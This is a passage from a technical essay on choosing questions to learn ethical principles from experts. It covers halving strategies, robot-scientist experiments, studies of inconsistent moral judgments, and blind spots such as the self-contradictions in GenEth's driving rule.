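| How the cases are chosen | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| By a teacher who knows the rule | 4 |
| By halving, as above | 7 |
| In random order, skipping cases that dominance has settled | 8.5 on average |
| In random order, skipping nothing | 15.2 on average |

The last figure, 4 × 19/5, is the average position of the last of four particular cases in a shuffled list of 18. The third row comes from adding up each cell's chance of appearing before any cell that would settle it.

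Most of the advantage over random order thus comes from skipping questions whose answers are already known. Choosing the most even split saves only one or two more judgments on this small grid. Comparison with a random baseline that includes many redundant questions can therefore make clever selection look more valuable than it is.

### The three rules left after MedEthEx's training cases

MedEthEx's four training cases leave three of the 175 rules. These three differ only in the two open cells, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and harm but no benefit is at stake. The table shows what each possible next question would settle.

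| Next question | Answer | Rules left | Verdicts settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harm, no benefit | Try again | 1 | Both open cells |
| Some harm, no benefit | Accept | 2 | This cell only |
| Severe harm, no benefit | Try again | 2 | This cell only |
| Severe harm, no benefit | Accept | 1 | Both open cells |
| Any of the other 16 cases | As already implied | 3 | Nothing new |

If the three rules are equally likely, each of the two useful questions gives an average of 0.92 bits of information, and the learner needs an average of 1.67 questions to identify the rule. A designer who trusts Ross's view that harm weighs more might instead assign 80% probability to the rule that tries again in both cells and 10% to each of the others. The question about mild harm then gives an average of 0.72 bits, and the question about severe harm gives 0.47 bits. The learner needs an average of 1.2 questions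 if it starts with mild harm and 1.9 if it starts with severe harm.

The mild case is also the better test of Ross's view, because the ethicist could contradict that view by answering "accept". Anderson and colleagues' learner had no step to detect that several rules remained or to get the ethicist's answer on a case where those rules differed.

### Experiments on yeast

The best-known ILP systems that choose their own questions learned about biology or the behaviour of simulated agents, not ethics. But like a system learning ethical principles, each has a set of candidate rules and must choose what to test next.

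*Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001) presented ASE-Progol, a program that works out which yeast genes are involved in making certain amino acids. Each trial tests whether yeast lacking one gene grows when given particular nutrients. Craven's lecture slides, *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (2009), give an example. Yeast lacking one gene did not grow when given the chemical chorismate, but it did grow when given prephenate, the next chemical in the chain of reactions. This suggests that the missing gene normally helps turn chorismate into prephenate.

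Trials differ in price, so ASE-Progol tries to minimise the expected cost of finding the right hypothesis rather than the number of trials. If *H* is the set of candidate hypotheses and *T* the set of available trials, the minimum expected cost is

EC(H, T) = min over t in T of [ Cₜ + p(t) × EC(H₊, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H₋, T − t) ].

Here Cₜ is the cost of trial *t*, and p(t) is the probability of a positive result, such as growth. H₊ and H₋ are the hypotheses that would remain after a positive and a negative result. The total cost is the cost of the trial plus the cost of finishing from the remaining hypotheses, which is zero when only one is left.

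The definition is recursive because the cost of each trial depends on the best choices after it. As Bryant and colleagues explain, finding the cheapest sequence belongs to a class of problems (NP-hard) for which nobody has an efficient general method. ASE-Progol therefore looks only one trial ahead and estimates the rest:

EC(H, T) ≈ min over t in T of [ Cₜ + p(t) × C̄ × J(H₊) + (1 − p(t)) × C̄ × J(H₋) ].

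C̄ is the average cost of the other trials. J(H) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h), with each logarithm rounded to a whole number, estimates how many more trials the learner will need. The probability p(h) is higher for simple hypotheses that explain many results and don't predict results that did not occur. If all trials cost the same and all hypotheses are equally likely, minimising this estimate is the same as halving, apart from the rounding.

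In simulated trials, Bryant and colleagues compared ASE-Progol with choosing trials at random and with always choosing the cheapest. ASE-Progol reached about 88% accuracy using chemicals that cost five orders of magnitude less than those random selection used to reach the same accuracy. Always choosing the cheapest trial cost even less, but it took 10 days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 6 for random selection and 4 for ASE-Progol.

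The saving in days is a better guide to what an ethics learner could gain than the saving in money, much of which depends on the wide range of chemical prices. In a later version of the experiment, the price list in Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* runs from 10 units for the cheapest chemical to 9,375 for the most expensive. An ethicist may need longer for a difficult case than for an easy one, but hardly 900 times as long. The cost term could still be useful in ethics, because it would let a learner choose two quick questions over one that requires a panel of specialists.

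### The Robot Scientist

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) connected the method to a laboratory robot that grew real yeast. The Robot Scientist's experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. In the earlier simulations, the cheapest-first strategy had cost less than ASE-Progol, so this ranking does not always hold. In a comparison that Craven quotes, the robot needed about as many rounds of experiments as the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists.

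Eight genes and 45 combinations of nutrients gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or ten days, would be enough for most genes. But for five of the eight genes, several hypotheses still fitted at the end because, according to Aberystwyth University, the chemicals needed to separate them were not available. An ethics learner could get stuck in the same way if nobody can think of a realistic situation that would separate its remaining rules.

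In *Active learning of digenic functions with boolean matrix logic programming*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2024) applied the same cost formula to a much larger problem. They removed one known function of a gene from a model of the bacterium *E. coli* and had their program recover it from 1,052 candidates. The program could choose from 3,927 experiments, whose results came from simulations and existing data. It reliably found the right answer with 20 chosen experiments, whereas more than 250 random ones were not enough. Halving the candidates with every experiment, which is the ideal, would have taken about ten.

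Ai and colleagues also give a bound on the number of examples that an active learner needs:

s(active) ≤ ε / (ε + φ) × s(passive) + c.

In this formula, ε is the error the user will tolerate, and φ is the smaller side's share of the candidates in the least even split the learner has to use. If ε is 5% and every question puts at least 20% of the candidates on each side, the fraction is one fifth. The constant *c* does not shrink, so the formula guarantees little on a grid with only 18 cases. But the formula does explain why the gains were so much larger in the bacterium, where nearly all the candidates will often agree on the result of a random experiment.

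### Learning from bees when the candidates are too many to list

According to Hocquette and Muggleton, the Robot Scientist chose among 15 hypotheses. Their own learner has an unlimited number to choose from, so it samples up to a fixed number of rules that fit the examples so far, and it gives simpler rules a higher probability. It then calculates the expected information from each available example and requests the label of the example with the most.

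One of their tasks was to learn how a honeybee finds pollen. A bee that has found a flower performs a waggle dance in the hive to indicate its direction. Suppose an observer sees a dance that points right, then sees another bee fly right and find pollen. This fits both "fly right until you reach a flower" and "fly in the direction the dance indicates". An observation with the flower on the left would separate the two rules, whatever the result. MedEthEx's chemotherapy case has the same ambiguity, because harm and benefit both favour trying again.

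The other task was to learn grammars that accept or reject strings of zeros and ones depending, for example, on whether they have an odd number of zeros. Hocquette and Muggleton compared their active learner with one that received random examples.

| Task | Accuracy reached | Chosen examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammars | 75% | 5 | 12 |
| Grammars | 80% | 7 | 15 |
| Grammars | 85% | 11 | 22 |
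| Bee strategy | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Bee strategy | 90% | 3 | 6 |

They conclude that active learning can at least halve the number of examples needed. This holds in every row of the five except the bee strategy at 80%. The random learner also received examples on which its candidates already agreed, so some of the difference may come from redundant questions, as on the treatment grid.

Sampling makes the method practical for larger ethical problems, such as GenEth's driving dilemma with its 18,225 combinations of differentials. But it can also cause the learner to stop too early. If all 50 sampled rules agree on a case, the learner does not ask about it, even though some rule outside the sample may disagree. Favouring simple rules increases this risk when the right rule has many conditions.

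*ABLE*, a recent system that learns how genes switch one another on and off, includes a way to decide when to stop testing. A neural network proposes a rule, and a separate program checks whether any other rule also fits the data. If none does, the program certifies the rule. Otherwise, it identifies the missing combination of inputs that the experimenter should test next.

Such a checker would not have certified MedEthEx's rule on the treatment grid and would have identified the two open cells. Its certificate would still depend on the list of inputs, because it guarantees only that no other rule with those inputs fits. *ABLE* has also worked only with simulated experiments that always return the correct result, and a person answering moral questions can't be expected to always be right.

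### Finding out which definition of fairness people use

Researchers have also chosen questions in this way to learn about moral views. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, wanted to know which of four definitions best matches people's judgments of whether an algorithm discriminates. Each definition requires a certain rate to be equal across groups. If the algorithm predicts who will commit another crime, the rates are:

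- for demographic parity, the share of people whom it predicts will reoffend;
- for error parity, the share of its predictions that are wrong;
- for false discovery parity, the share of its predictions of reoffending that are wrong;
- for false negative parity, the share of actual reoffenders whom it misses.

Each question showed ten imaginary people, what actually happened to them, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why. Each participant answered at most 20 of the 9,262 possible questions.

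With four definitions and perfectly reliable answers, two well-chosen questions could be enough. People are less reliable than that, so the program does not discard a definition after one contrary answer. It lowers the definition's probability, and more sharply when the definition rates the two algorithms very differently. For each possible question *t*, it calculates

Δ(t) = Σₒ P(o) Σᵢ P(hᵢ | o)² − Σᵢ P(hᵢ)²,

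where *o* is one of the two possible answers and hᵢ is one of the definitions. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It equals 0.25 when the four definitions are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. The program asks the question that is expected to raise this sum the most.

This score differs from expected information. With four equally likely definitions, a question that cleanly separates two from the other two raises the sum to 0.5 on average, and so does a question that separates one from the other three. The even split scores higher under the entropy formula.

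In simulations, it took about 20 chosen questions to identify the definition an artificial participant was using, compared with at least 600 random ones. The reduction is much larger than on the treatment grid because the answers are noisy and many of the 9,262 questions hardly distinguish the definitions.

Srivastava and colleagues then tested 100 people on predictions of crime and another 100 on predictions of skin cancer. Demographic parity matched 80% of the first group and 73% of the second, with a probability above 80%. No definition matched 14% of the first group or 24% of the second. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with other definitions, they could not confidently classify most participants.

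The result for skin cancer is less secure than the main figure suggests. In a smaller test, participants chose their explanation from menus that displayed the relevant rates. Demographic parity matched 17 of 20 people on crime but 9 of 20 on skin cancer. The paper calls this a majority, which is true of the two groups combined but not of the skin cancer group.

The option of matching no definition is valuable because a learner that eliminates a candidate after one contrary answer would either have assigned these people to whichever definition survived or have run out of candidates. But the study could not discover a fifth definition, since the researchers chose every question to separate the four they started with. It also could not show how people trade fairness against accuracy, because the two algorithms in each question were equally accurate. The researchers asked about this trade-off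 in a separate survey, where people gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high.

### Choosing a policy for scarce hospital beds

A learner doesn't always need to identify a person's rule exactly. If two candidate rules would lead to the same action in practice, separating them wastes a question. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used a method that takes this into account. It looks for the policy with the highest value to the person under the least favourable preferences that still fit their answers. It then asks the question that raises this worst-case value most, assuming the least helpful reply.

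They applied it to deciding which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds when there are too few. Using British data, they simulated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time. They described each policy by its results, such as the years of life saved and the chances of survival in six age groups. Participants on a website for paid online tasks imagined that they worked in a hospital and compared two policies at a time.

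Each of the 193 participants whose answers passed the quality checks answered ten chosen questions and ten random ones, in either order. The program recommended a policy from each set of answers, and the participant compared the two recommendations without knowing where they came from. About a fifth were indifferent or received the same policy twice. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 favoured the policy from the chosen questions and 61 favoured the policy from the random ones.

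So the chosen questions did help real people, but for about two in five of those with a preference, the random questions led to the better policy. Simulations of active learning tend to show a much larger advantage. Johnston and colleagues also assume that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its features, and fixed weights cannot express MedEthEx's rule. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which chosen questions sometimes did no better than random ones when people's moral preferences changed during the questioning or the learner used the wrong kind of model.

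### Questions written by language models

All these learners pick questions from a fixed list or build them from a fixed list of features. A language model can write new questions, an approach that *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, 2023) calls *generative active task elicitation*. The model interviews a person to find out what they want, either by asking open-ended questions or by inventing unusual cases for them to judge. It then uses the whole conversation to predict their decisions.

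Li tested it on checking email addresses, recommending content and moral reasoning. In preregistered experiments, people's answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled. People reported that the method took less effort than either alternative, and that the questions brought up considerations they had not thought of.

This last result addresses a weakness of halving. A learner restricted to harm, benefit and autonomy can calculate which of 18 questions is best, but its questions will never cover whether the patient has small children. A language model's questions might, and if the answer changes the ethicist's verdict, the designer learns that the list of duties is incomplete. But a model that writes questions freely has no explicit set of candidate rules, so nobody can count how many an answer eliminates or show that only one is left.

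The two methods could work together to learn a principle. The learner would choose the combination of duty levels that best splits its candidate rules, and the language model would turn it into a realistic story. Afterwards the model could ask the ethicist what else would have changed her mind. Hocquette and Muggleton warn that people may not understand artificially constructed examples, so someone would need to check that the story makes sense and has the intended duty levels.

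A language model can phrase questions well and still choose poor ones to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests how well models choose, using puzzles that lack some of the facts needed to solve them. In one type, the model has to work out whether a particular gene ends up active. It is given the rules by which the genes affect one another but only some of their starting values, and it needs up to four more. The experimenters know which values would settle the answer, so they can check whether the model asks for them. No such list of correct questions exists for an ethicist's views, so a designer would have to judge the questions by how well the resulting rule predicts the ethicist's verdicts on new cases.

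## When the people answering are inconsistent or hard to model

Halving removes every candidate rule that conflicts with an answer, so it works only if the answers are right. On the treatment grid, its second question was about a fully autonomous refusal with severe harm and no benefit at stake. Suppose the ethicist would normally say "accept" but this time says "try again". By dominance, the learner infers that the worker should also try again when the harm is severe and there is some benefit or a large one at stake. Even if every other answer is correct, the final rule is wrong in three of the 18 cells. Under that rule, the worker would keep pressing the patient who refused the antibiotic on religious grounds.

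The learner cannot detect this mistake because it asks only questions that earlier answers have left open, so no later answer can contradict an earlier one. Redundant questions could have exposed the mistake, but halving skips them.

People are also most likely to slip on the kind of question that halving tends to select. Candidate rules tend to disagree about cases near the boundary, where the reasons on each side are often almost balanced. Some boundary cases are easy to judge, as the antibiotic case was for the bioethicists. But on a finer scale each step changes less, so more of the boundary cases are close calls.

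### Asking people the same questions for two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently people answer such questions. Members of the public decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

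In one of the six, patient A would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week. A has an elderly dependant, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week. B has no dependants, has waited three years and is obese. People chose A 53% of the time. On average, each person went against their own usual choice in 14% of their answers.

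For the four repeated comparisons that divided people most, this measure of inconsistency ranged from 10% to 14%, although the abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. For comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, it was 1% or less. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score a little under 50%, so 14% is a lot of inconsistency. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies were completely consistent on all six comparisons.

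Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On the divisive comparisons, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over the others. The number of differences between the patients does not seem to explain it either, because one pair differed in all five features and still got the same answer 99% of the time. The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the two patients were in a person's own estimation, which Boerstler and colleagues calculated from that person's other answers. They point out that close calls are also the most informative about where someone's boundary lies.

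Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person arises because a model fitted to one session of answers is imprecise. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 89% of the time.

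Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight features and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who completed at least three sessions. These people changed their answers to repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when they found the comparison difficult. Models' prediction error rates were also 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least steady people than for the steadiest.

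Some people relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a learner should trust their early answers, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish the two.

Both studies asked laypeople about hypothetical patients. Ethicists who spend an hour on a case may answer more consistently than people who spend eight seconds, but neither study tested this.

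### When chosen questions still win

Keswani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test how inconsistent answers affect a learner that chooses its questions. Most of the simulated people gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1 and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The simulations used 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 comparisons, with 50 simulated people in each setting.

One learner chose the comparison closest to its current estimate of the boundary. A second, Bayesian learner tracked the probability of different sets of weights and chose the comparison with the most expected information. A third chose at random. Keswani and colleagues scored each learner on how well it predicted the answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

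Both ways of choosing questions beat random choice as long as the simulated people kept the same weights and answered without noise. The table shows the results when one of the assumptions failed.

| Problem | Where chosen questions still won | Where they gained little or did worse |
|---|---|---|
| The person's weights change after 10, 20 or 30 answers | With five features, the Bayesian learner often overtook random choice within 10 to 20 further answers | With ten features and a late or drastic change, both methods often matched random choice or fell below it |
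| The person follows if-then rules, but the learner assumes weights | With many features, the Bayesian learner was slightly ahead | With few features, both methods matched random choice or fell below it |
| The importance of one feature depends on another | With few such interactions | With many |
| The person uses features that the learner cannot see | With few missing features | With many |
| Noise affects the answer, especially in close calls | The Bayesian learner stayed ahead even with a lot of noise | The learner that asked nearest the boundary lost its advantage as noise increased |
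| The weights themselves vary from one question to the next | With very little noise, if at all | At almost every level of noise tested |

When the people answering change their minds, learning becomes harder because the learner has concentrated its questions around a boundary that has since moved. Random questions are less efficient at first, but they do not depend on the old answers.

The Bayesian learner copes better with noisy answers because it can take account of how unreliable each one is likely to be. With noisy answers, the expected information H(p) from the halving calculations becomes

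H(p̄) − Σ P(h) H(pₕ),

where pₕ is the chance of "try again" if rule *h* is right, and p̄ is the average of these chances across the rules. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner already knew the rule.

This can reverse the ranking of questions. Halving ranked the case with some harm, no benefit and a refusal that is not fully autonomous above the most severe case with a fully autonomous refusal. Suppose the ethicist slips 14% of the time on the milder case and 1% of the time on the severe one, figures borrowed from the kidney study. The milder case then provides 0.39 bits of information and the severe one 0.45, so the severe case is now the better choice because its answer is more reliable, even though it splits the possibilities less evenly.

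It is hard to tell which kind of noise real people produce. People's answers vary more in close calls, which suggests noise in the answers themselves, but varying weights would also flip close calls most often. The simulations tested each problem separately, whereas a real person might change their mind, follow if-then rules and waver at the same time.

The hospital-bed experiment by Johnston and colleagues is still encouraging, because chosen questions did help real people. In preference training for language models, however, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that random selection is hard to improve on.

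### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Ten used a threshold or adjusted a feature in some other way before comparing the patients. One looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Another did not want to weigh two children losing a parent against one, and so counted dependants only as present or absent.

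No fixed weights for each year and each dependant can reproduce a strict version of the rule about years. Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less. One extra dependant must then outweigh five years, but six years must outweigh two dependants, which is impossible with constant weights. A principle made of minimums can express the rule in two clauses. A patient has priority if she would gain at least six more years, or if she would gain at most five fewer years and has at least one more dependant.

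This participant cared whether there were any dependants, not how many, which is a problem for both kinds of model if they use only differences. Two dependants against one gives the same difference as one against none, but only the second comparison mattered to the participant. The designer would have to change the scale before training, and would learn this from the participant's explanation.

Six of the 20 people interviewed lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and four changed an opinion during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Others wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues note that people who fill in missing details differently on different occasions may give inconsistent answers, even if their values stay the same.

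Some moral views cannot show up in a single comparison. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give the example of someone who does not want a decision rule to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whether a particular choice serves that aim depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. They prove that answers to separate comparisons cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this kind. Asking more questions of the same form would not help. Adding more clauses to a principle would not help either, because a principle also judges each case by itself.

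### The order of the questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two other groups pairs of hypothetical moral cases, varying which came first. Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups'. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The best-known pair involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a man into its path. People who see the switch case first usually accept diverting the trolley but condemn pushing the man. Those who see the pushing case first tend to condemn both. The order therefore affects judgments about the switch more than judgments about pushing.

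*Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014) describes a follow-up that recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group from other fields, and also varied the wording of a choice between public health programmes. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports that order and wording influenced the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case did not reduce the effects.

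A survey can give different people the same cases in different orders and average out the effect of order. A learner that chooses each question based on previous answers can't shuffle the cases as freely. If the first case influences the answer to the second, that answer eliminates candidate rules and determines the third case. The learner could infer different principles from two ethicists with the same considered views because one of them made a mistake on the first question.

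Asking the ethicist to approve the finished principle would not be an independent check either, because answering the questions may have changed which principles she finds convincing, as the 2012 experiment suggests. A second ethicist who has not seen the sequence would be a better judge.

Four cases on the treatment grid split the 175 rules equally well, so the learner could start with a different one for each ethicist without making the first question less informative. If the resulting principles differ, the designer can check whether the order of the cases affected the answers, although the ethicists may simply disagree.

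### Questions that describe nothing real

A learner that generates its own cases may ask about something that does not exist. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) describes how Baum and Lang tried this approach in 1992 with a neural network for reading handwritten characters. The program generated images for people to label, but many contained only meaningless hybrids of characters.

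Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe one typical question as a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers. Querying the blur made sense because it lay between the two digits, but it had no correct label to learn.

The counterpart in ethics is a combination of features that fits no possible situation. In the treatment dilemma, only 36 of the 729 triples of duty differentials describe a possible patient (counting both orders of the two actions), so a learner that picked triples at random would get a possible patient about one time in twenty.

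An impossible patient is also harder to spot than a blurred digit. A language model can turn almost any numbers into a fluent story, and the person judging it may correct whatever does not make sense without saying so. The learner then records her verdict on the corrected case under the original numbers.

According to Settles, the standard solution is to draw questions from a pool of real examples. For ethics, the pool could be a file of cases from hospital ethics committees. Realistic questions may still be hard to answer, though, and the pool may contain no case that separates the remaining rules. On a small grid, the designer can instead list the possible combinations beforehand and let the learner choose only from those.

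### Remedies for unsteady answers

Repeating a question helps if the mistakes are independent. Suppose a person has a 14% chance of answering each of the seven halving questions wrongly. The chance of getting all seven right is 35%. If the learner repeats each question until two answers agree, the chance rises to 68%, but the learner has to ask about 16 questions instead of seven. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions at different times when the stakes are high and some of the questions are hard. Shuffling the details, as they did, makes people less likely to repeat an answer from memory.

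Asking a question again cannot correct what Angluin and colleagues call a persistent error, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer. The learner then has to compare answers to related questions. For rules that obey a form of dominance, they describe an efficient method that tolerates a limited number of persistent errors. But the method requires someone who can reliably produce a counterexample to any incorrect draft of the rule. In ethics, that person would need the judgment that the learner is trying to acquire.

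Adding some random questions gives the learner a chance to catch contradictions. The slip described at the start of this section leaves three cells of the learned rule wrong, and three different cells chosen at random would include at least one of them 44% of the time. A slip on one of the four cells that can't be inferred from the others by dominance would be harder to catch, because only that cell would be wrong and no other answer could contradict it. Three random questions would include that cell one time in six.

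Settles describes a related approach in which the learner chooses questions at random but favours informative ones. The case for mixing random and chosen questions in ethics is still indirect. Keswani and colleagues' simulations show that a learner can recover better from a person's change of mind with purely random questions than with purely chosen ones, but they did not test a mixture.

Their suggestion to give recent answers more weight has a similar limit. It would help when someone's views are settling but make matters worse when someone is getting tired.

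Letting people answer "undecided" avoids forcing them to choose arbitrarily. Flanigan and Si distinguish indecision caused by conflict, as in choosing between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers, from indecision caused by indifference, as in choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when people didn't say which kind it was. An "undecided" answer shows that a case is close to the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other, which a forced choice doesn't show.

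People may also decline difficult questions until they have seen enough examples to make up their minds. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* proves that a learner can still succeed in this case but needs extra questions, and that the number depends on when the person becomes able to decide.

Someone still has to decide what the finished rule should do in the undecided cases. Angluin and colleagues allow it to classify them either way, reasoning that if nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the label does not matter. That reasoning does not apply to allocating kidneys because, as Boerstler and colleagues observe, the outcome matters to the patients even though the person choosing may be indifferent. Anderson and Anderson's consensus requirement does not resolve this, because it restricts only the training cases.

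Asking people for their reasons helps most when the model of them is wrong. The interviews revealed thresholds, missing information and features whose importance depended on other features. A list of choices would have shown these only indirectly. In their 2025 study of changing answers, Keswani and colleagues also call for data on reasons, because a reason may show whether someone has changed their mind or just lost concentration.

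The supporting evidence comes from only 20 interviews, and people's explanations were often incomplete. Many said that assigning weights to features best described their method, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Explaining a choice can also change it. Two participants revised their view of whether dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why. A learner that asks for reasons therefore needs to let people change earlier answers, and it should keep both versions so the designer can see what changed.

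## How missing cases become errors in the learned rule

Careful and consistent judges can still produce a bad principle if nobody asks them about some kinds of situation. A *coverage gap* is a kind of situation that no training case represents. It becomes a *blind spot* if the learned principle gives a wrong or contradictory verdict there without warning. Some gaps are harmless because dominance settles the verdict or the learner happens to guess correctly.

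### How the learner fills a gap

GenEth raises a minimum only when a negative example requires it, and a minimum left at the bottom of its scale has no effect. If that example is missing, the rule lacks a condition, and the clause applies to more situations than it should.

Anderson and Anderson chose this design deliberately. They want a principle to be no more specific than the training cases require, so that it can give provisional verdicts on other cases. They compared GenEth with a decision tree, another kind of learned rule, and objected to the tree partly because it covered fewer cases outside the training set. But wider coverage is an advantage only if the extra verdicts are right.

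Some models of legal precedent decide fewer cases. The dissertation *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* builds on a model that gives a verdict only where dominance determines one. In GenEth's driving dilemma, such a model would leave most combinations of duty differentials undecided. The car would still have to act in those cases, but its designers would know which verdicts were guesses.

The case of the driver speeding to a hospital prevents an error in the clause about speeding. It is the source of the clause's condition that the action be at most 1 worse on preventing harm. Swapping the case's actions gives a negative example in which taking control is 2 better on the speed limit and 2 worse on preventing harm. Without the condition, the clause would wrongly cover this example.

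The clause about lane-keeping has no such condition, because no training case describes a driver who leaves the lane to save someone. In the closest case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. But Anderson and Anderson give both actions the same values for lane-keeping and for preventing collisions, since the car changes lanes and misses the object either way. Both differentials are zero, so the learner can learn only about autonomy from this case.

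### Six contradictions in GenEth's driving rule

The calculation below applies GenEth's five published clauses to each pair of duties. It does not appear in Anderson and Anderson's papers. In each conflict, one action is better by 2 on the first duty, the other is better by 2 on the second, and the two are equal on everything else.

| Duties in conflict | Did they conflict in the training cases? | Action that the rule ranks higher |
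|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping and autonomy | Yes | The one that keeps to the lane |
| Speed limit and autonomy | Yes | The one that keeps to the limit |
| Preventing harm and autonomy | Yes | The one that prevents harm |
| Preventing harm and speed limit | Yes, with autonomy on harm's side | The one that prevents harm |
| Preventing collisions and autonomy | Yes, but only with harm on collision's side | Each above the other |
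| Preventing collisions and lane-keeping | No | Each above the other |
| Preventing collisions and speed limit | No | Each above the other |
| Preventing collisions and preventing harm | No | Each above the other |
| Lane-keeping and speed limit | No | Each above the other |
| Lane-keeping and preventing harm | No | Each above the other |

The rule contradicts itself on six of the ten pairs, including all five that never conflict in the training cases. The next table shows two of the six. "Yes" means the action satisfies the clause, and the rule ranks an action higher if it satisfies even one clause.

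| Clause | Lane +2, harm −2 | Harm +2, lane −2 | Collision +2, autonomy −2 | Autonomy +2, collision −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 better on lane-keeping | Yes | No | No | No |
| At least 1 better on preventing collisions | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least 1 better on preventing harm | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least 1 better on the speed limit and at most 1 worse on harm | No | No | No | No |
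| At most 1 worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and harm | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a driver steers out of the lane to avoid a fallen cyclist, and the car could take control and steer back. The lane-keeping clause favours taking control, but the car would then hit the cyclist, so the clause about harm favours leaving the driver in control.

Or suppose a driver is about to hit an empty parked car at low speed, with nobody at risk. The collision clause favours taking control, but the last clause favours leaving the driver in control because it sets no limit on how much worse an action may be at preventing collisions. In the hay-bale case, the only training case in which these two duties conflict, leaving the driver in control also risked serious harm. The condition on harm already excluded that case, so the learner did not need a condition on collisions.

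In all six training cases, taking control is 2 worse on autonomy than leaving the driver in control. The cyclist's case would therefore involve autonomy as well as harm and lane-keeping. The contradiction would remain, because neither of the clauses that cause it includes autonomy. The same is true of the other four pairs that never conflicted in training.

A defender of GenEth could read these results as ties. Anderson and Anderson describe the starting principle, which ranks every action above every other, as treating all actions as equally good. But a tie between hitting the cyclist and leaving the lane is already a wrong verdict. The ties are also inconsistent with one another, as three actions show:

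- Action A keeps to the lane and the speed limit but lets someone come to harm.
- Action B leaves the lane, keeps to the limit and prevents the harm.
- Action C keeps to the lane, breaks the limit and prevents the harm.

If each conflict is again one of two degrees, the rule ties A with B and B with C but ranks C above A. Anderson and Anderson want machines to use such a principle to sort whole lists of actions, which requires a consistent order.

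In 12,995 of the 18,225 combinations of differentials, or 71%, the rule ranks each of the two actions above the other. The share is also 71% if taking control always scores 2 lower on autonomy, as it does in the training cases. Neither figure is an error rate for real driving, since many combinations would never occur on a road and in a few the two actions may be equally good. But the rule always produces a ranking, so the car gets no signal when it reaches a situation its training did not cover.

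Anderson and Anderson warn that the principle does not cover "all the interactions possible of the behaviors that are present", and they expect further cases to refine it. One more case would be enough to refine it for the cyclist. If an ethicist said to leave the driver in control in the swapped example, the learner would have to add a harm condition to the lane-keeping clause.

Contradictions are relatively easy blind spots to find, because a designer can swap the two actions and check whether the rule prefers each to the other. This check would find no contradiction in the two cells that MedEthEx's training cases left open, because its rule gives a single verdict in each.

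### Features that vary together

A training set can include every relevant feature and still leave a gap if some features always change together. Bench-Capon (1993) showed this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, using an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Because he had written the rules himself, he could check which of them a neural network had learned.

An applicant had to meet six conditions:

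- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man;
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- be married to the patient;
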